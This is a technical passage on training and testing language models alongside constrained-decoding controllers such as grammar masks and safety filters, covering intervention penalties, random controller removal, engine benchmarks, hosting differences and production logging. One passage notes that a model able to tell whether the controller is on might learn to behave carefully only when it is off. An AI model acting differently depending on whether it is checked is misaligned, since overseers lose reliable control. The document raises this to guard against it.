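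**The controller can stay on throughout training.** This makes training match deployment, and in the robot experiments it generally gave the best or nearly the best results with the filter running. It suits a grammar mask that is complete, takes little compute and is always part of the system. If the mask fails, the resulting text may not parse, but a program can detect that and stop. Training this way is a poor choice on its own if a controller failure could go unnoticed and do harm.

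**Penalising interventions** teaches the model to stay within the rule by itself, but also teaches it the filter's mistakes. The developer should start with a small penalty, then compare results with and without the controller as the penalty increases. The size of the penalty can matter less than expected in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of eight otherwise equal rollouts trigger an intervention, their advantage is −1 whether the penalty is 0.2 or 0.02.

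A token mask removes forbidden tokens before the model picks one, so there may be no rejected proposals to count. The developer can instead use the distortion penalty described earlier, log(1/$Z_t$), which also works better when the model puts nearly all its probability on forbidden tokens. If they hold 99% of the probability, the penalty's gradient pushes their scores down 100 times as strongly as the gradient of a penalty on their total probability.

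**Switching the controller off at random** makes the model act without it in some rollouts. Suppose that the filter in the first example is off 20% of the time, and that an unsafe action earns 0 when it is off. The unsafe action then earns 0.8 on average, the same as with a penalty of 0.2, but the lower reward comes from real consequences instead of the filter's judgement. The useful third action, which the overcautious filter blocks half the time, earns 1.1 when the filter is off and 1.05 on average when it is on. This averages 1.06 overall, so the model keeps using the action, whereas the penalty made the model give it up.

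Randomly removing the controller during training allows unsafe actions to happen, so it requires a simulation or sandbox where they can do no harm. The reward also has to detect violations. Otherwise, a reply that discloses private information earns as much as a safe one, and the model wouldn't learn to avoid the disclosure. If the model almost never writes valid output without the mask, nearly all its unmasked rollouts will earn 0, so it makes sense to start with the mask always on and remove it more often as the model improves. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues mention earlier robotics projects that phased out the filter during training.

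For methods that compare rollouts within a group, the controller should be either on or off for the whole group. Otherwise a rollout can get a high advantage just because the controller helped it. If the aim is to prepare the model for unexpected controller failures, the prompt also shouldn't reveal whether the controller is on. A model that can tell might learn to be careful only when the controller is off.

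The training-wheels method of Liu, Ramachandran and colleagues also trains the small model with different amounts of help, but the model's prompt always includes the limit.

| Design | Behaviour if the controller fails | Main cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | Training may not have shaped it | Possible dependence | A complete mask that always runs |
| Penalty for interventions | Usually better, but still with some violations | Copies the controller's mistakes | An accurate checker that might sometimes be unavailable |
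| Random removal | The model has practised without help | Violations during training | A sandboxed task with a reward that detects violations |

A developer can combine a small penalty with random removal. If a single violation would be serious, they should keep the controller on in the finished system whichever design they use, because the drone still broke its limits after training with the largest penalty.

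## Testing the pair, and retesting when either part changes

A newly trained model should replace the old one only if it does better in the system that will run it. To check this, a developer can run both models on the same requests with the controller on, which shows whether users will get better results. Repeating the runs with the controller off shows how training changed the model itself and how much the new model depends on the controller.

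### What to score

Task success should mean that the content is right, because nonsense can easily pass a format check. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. One model, working under a mask, got full marks for calling an email tool even though the body of its message was only a list of numbers from 1 to 5. The score was based only on which fields were present.

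A validator separate from the masking software should check whether outputs are valid, because faulty masking software would accept the invalid outputs it let through. The intervention rate is the share of outputs that the controller changed. Compute and time are best measured per correct answer, including retries, scoring and grammar compilation.

The developer should also make the controller fail on purpose, for example by stopping it mid-answer, delaying it past its time limit and giving it a schema it can't compile. The developer then records whether the system returns an error, tries again or sends unmasked output.

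Detecting rare failures requires a large test. If a model makes no forbidden tool calls in 2,000 requests, its true rate of forbidden calls could still be as high as about 0.15%, or about 1,500 a day for a service with a million daily requests.

If only the controller changes, three runs are enough: the model alone, the model with the old controller, and the model with the new one. If both parts change at once, running the old and new models in all three conditions shows which change caused any difference in results.

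### An invented example

Suppose an assistant books travel by calling tools. A mask limits it to well-formed calls and to the tools each customer may use. The developer trained the new model with the mask always on, then tested both models on 2,000 requests with greedy decoding. All numbers in this table are invented.

| Measure | Old model, mask off | New model, mask off | Old model, mask on | New model, mask on |
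|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bookings | 71% | 58% | 78% | 86% |
| Valid calls | 90% | 66% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Valid but wrong | 19% | 8% | 21.5% | 13.8% |
| Outputs the mask changed | – | – | 10% | 34% |
| Calls to a forbidden tool | 0.5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Cost per 1,000 correct bookings | $2.82 | $3.28 | $2.69 | $2.33 |

With the mask on, the new model makes more correct bookings at a lower cost. Without the mask, it does 13 points worse than the old model. Its controller dependence is 28 points, compared with 7 for the old model.

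This hardly affects average success. Even if the system sends unmasked output whenever the mask fails, the new model makes more correct bookings overall unless the mask fails on more than 38% of requests. The increase in forbidden calls matters much more. For every 1,000 requests on which the mask fails, the old model makes about 5 forbidden calls and the new one makes about 40.

The new model is therefore acceptable if the system returns an error whenever the mask is missing, or if a separate permission check runs before any tool does. It is a bad choice if unmasked calls go straight to the tools, or if operators might switch the mask off to save time. Publishing the weights or reusing them in another product would also be risky, because other people may run them without the mask.

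### A model upgrade that failed under the mask

A new model can do better than an older one in every unmasked run and still do worse under a mask. Lee and colleagues found that, compared with free text, GPT-5.4 nano scored 2.5 points higher on average when the prompt only requested a format and 15.9 points lower when a mask enforced it. The table compares it with the older GPT-5 nano, using Lee and colleagues' averages over the three reasoning tasks.

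| Format | Requested, GPT-5 nano | Requested, GPT-5.4 nano | Enforced, GPT-5 nano | Enforced, GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 56.0% | 75.5% | 58.5% | 72.3% |
| XML | 56.8% | 70.9% | 52.4% | 37.4% |
| Markdown | 56.2% | 72.7% | 54.7% | 58.9% |
| LaTeX | 57.8% | 74.2% | 49.8% | 51.1% |

A developer who tested the upgrade only in JSON would have seen a gain of 14 points. With an XML mask, the same upgrade lost 15 points. In Markdown and LaTeX, it kept only a small part of the gain it showed without the mask.

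In their appendix, Lee and colleagues compare the same formats with and without the mask and conclude that the mask caused the collapse. With the mask, outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, as the model wrote the placeholder answers mentioned earlier. A general fault in the masking software seems unlikely, because GPT-5 nano did well with the same prompt and XML mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that training mainly on JSON is the underlying cause, but this remains untested because OpenAI's training is not public.

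The placeholders fitted the grammar, so a validity check would have missed the problem, but a log of output length would have shown it immediately.

### The same schema in different engines

Changing the masking engine also requires a retest. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected almost 10,000 real JSON schemas and tested six engines on them, counting how many schemas each engine accepted and how many led to a valid output in a single greedy run. The hard schemas in the table have 100 to 500 fields.

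| Engine | Function calls, accepted | Function calls, valid output | Hard schemas, accepted | Hard schemas, valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| No mask | – | 90% | – | 13% |

The open engines ran with Llama 3.2 1B and OpenAI's with its own model, so the last stage doesn't compare them fairly. The engine versions are also almost two years old, and the researchers released the benchmark through the Guidance project, whose engine did best. But the gaps on hard schemas are large enough that the choice of engine can determine whether the system works at all. For simple function calls, the open engines are nearly interchangeable. Outlines did badly mainly because it exceeded the 40-second limit.

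XGrammar accepted the largest number of hard schemas, but fewer than half of those it accepted led to valid output. This may be partly because its masks let invalid text through. Geng and colleagues also ran a second test covering 45 categories of JSON Schema features, though they caution that its results don't correspond directly to results on real schemas. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 categories but permitted invalid output in 38. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 and permitted invalid output in 1. XGrammar's checker was therefore unsound for many features, which is more dangerous than failing to compile them because an unsound mask appears to work, while a compile error is visible immediately.

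Some of these faults remain. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine for diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once. XGrammar 0.2.8 compiled 298 of the 305 schemas that this engine had rejected because of two difficult features. For 124 of the schemas, a search found text that XGrammar accepted even though the schema forbids it. For example, XGrammar accepted the number 0 for a schema that requires an object. An older version of XGrammar also wrongly accepted text for 123 of the 124. These schemas are unusually hard, so the share with faults is weak evidence about ordinary schemas. The search was also limited and may have missed further faults.

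A developer can run a similar check without a language model by testing the engine on a few valid and invalid examples for each schema in use. The engine should accept the valid examples and reject the invalid ones.

Developers should also repeat this check after software updates, because an update can replace the engine without any change to their own code. According to *GRID* (2026), which compares engines on a grammar for database queries, recent versions of Outlines have no engine of their own for such grammars and use llguidance by default. Compiling the grammar took 0.3 seconds with llguidance directly and 22 seconds through Outlines.

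An engine can also fail with one model and work with another. *XGrammar-2* (2026), which introduces a competing engine, reports that llguidance produced empty outputs with Qwen3-0.6B in one serving program, and made Llama 3.1 8B drift from English into other languages. The cause may be the connection between the engine and the serving program, but users would see the same bad output either way.

### The same weights at different hosts

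Many developers rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which chooses the prompt template, the sampling software and often the controller. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reports that the company's open-weight Kimi K2 models perform inconsistently across hosts. Moonshot's test for this, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the hosted model calls a tool in the same cases and whether the calls fit their schemas.

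vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how far apart the results can be. Each row covers about 4,000 requests.

| Service | Tool calls attempted | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| Moonshot, faster version | 1,301 | 1,301 |
| vLLM, before repairs | 248 | 218 |
| vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 |

Errors in the prompt caused most of the missing calls. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. It also converted empty messages into a form that the template printed as stray symbols. Separately, the parser discarded calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the official pattern.

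After the repairs, 24% of calls were still invalid, some of them because the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a mask called the Enforcer, and vLLM had no equivalent. Moonshot's perfect score therefore measures the model and mask together, but people who download the weights get only the model.

Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many reports of poor benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. It says that Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. The full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. It includes long mathematics answers because short tests can miss errors from compressed weights or faulty memory handling.

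Even a company that hosts its own model can break it by changing the sampler. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the company's new token-selection code triggered a hidden compiler bug in August 2025. InfoQ (2025) reports that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

A developer who uses a routing service may not know that the host has changed. OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* describes a router that reassesses hosts about every five minutes and is on by default for requests with tools. This may well improve the average result, but a test from last week could have measured a different host.

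### What to log in production

Every log entry should identify the model version, host, engine version, grammar, prompt template and sampling settings. The developer should also regularly rerun a fixed set of test requests. If results on the fixed set get worse, something in the system has changed, and repairing or reversing that change is usually better than retraining. If results get worse only on live requests, users are probably asking for different things, and new training may help.

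| Quantity | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Task success on a checked sample | It falls on live requests but holds on the fixed set | Retrain with examples of the new requests |
| Validity, by a separate validator | Any lasting fall | Repair the engine or the length limit, not the model |
| Permitted mass and intervention rate | Interventions rise and task success falls | Check that the checker is complete, then retrain with the mask |
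| Output length and stop reason | Answers shrink suddenly, or more of them reach the limit | Look for placeholders and blocked tokens before retraining |
| Scorer's ratings against checked results | Good answers no longer rank above bad ones | Retrain the scorer, which may have gone stale |
| Success and violations with the controller off, on the fixed set | They become worse than the plan for controller failures allows | Retrain with an intervention penalty or random removal |
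| Compile time and timeouts | They rise after a schema or software change | Simplify the schema or change the engine |

A rise in interventions alone doesn't justify training if the answers are as good as before. The rise may also be due to chance. With 5,000 requests a day and a normal intervention rate of 10%, the daily rate has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so a day above 11.3%, three standard deviations over normal, is worth investigating.

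Some changes call for retraining before any warning appears. For instance, a model trained with GrammarRL needs a new training run for each new grammar, so the budget for a grammar change should include that run.

### What a report must state

An outsider can't judge a pair from the model's name and one accuracy figure. Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that a hosted model is identified by its exact variant, host, interface, context limit, price, speed, reliability and the date of measurement. They work for a company that measures and routes such services, but their list is a sensible minimum. A report on a pair should also give the engine and its version, the full grammar or scorer, the prompt template, the sampling settings, the order in which controllers run, and whether the mask covers the model's reasoning.

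The results should include all four runs, with strict and lenient scores and the number of answers that changed in each direction. The report should also state what the controller did during training, whether any test problems appeared in training, and how much computation training and generation used.

Testers should count rejected schemas and timeouts as failures in their main result, and report what the user receives when one occurs. OpenAI's engine produced valid output for every hard schema it accepted, but it accepted only 9% of the hard schemas. Speed figures can also mislead, because an engine that rejects difficult schemas will look fast. Geng and colleagues therefore compared speeds only on schemas that all the engines could process.
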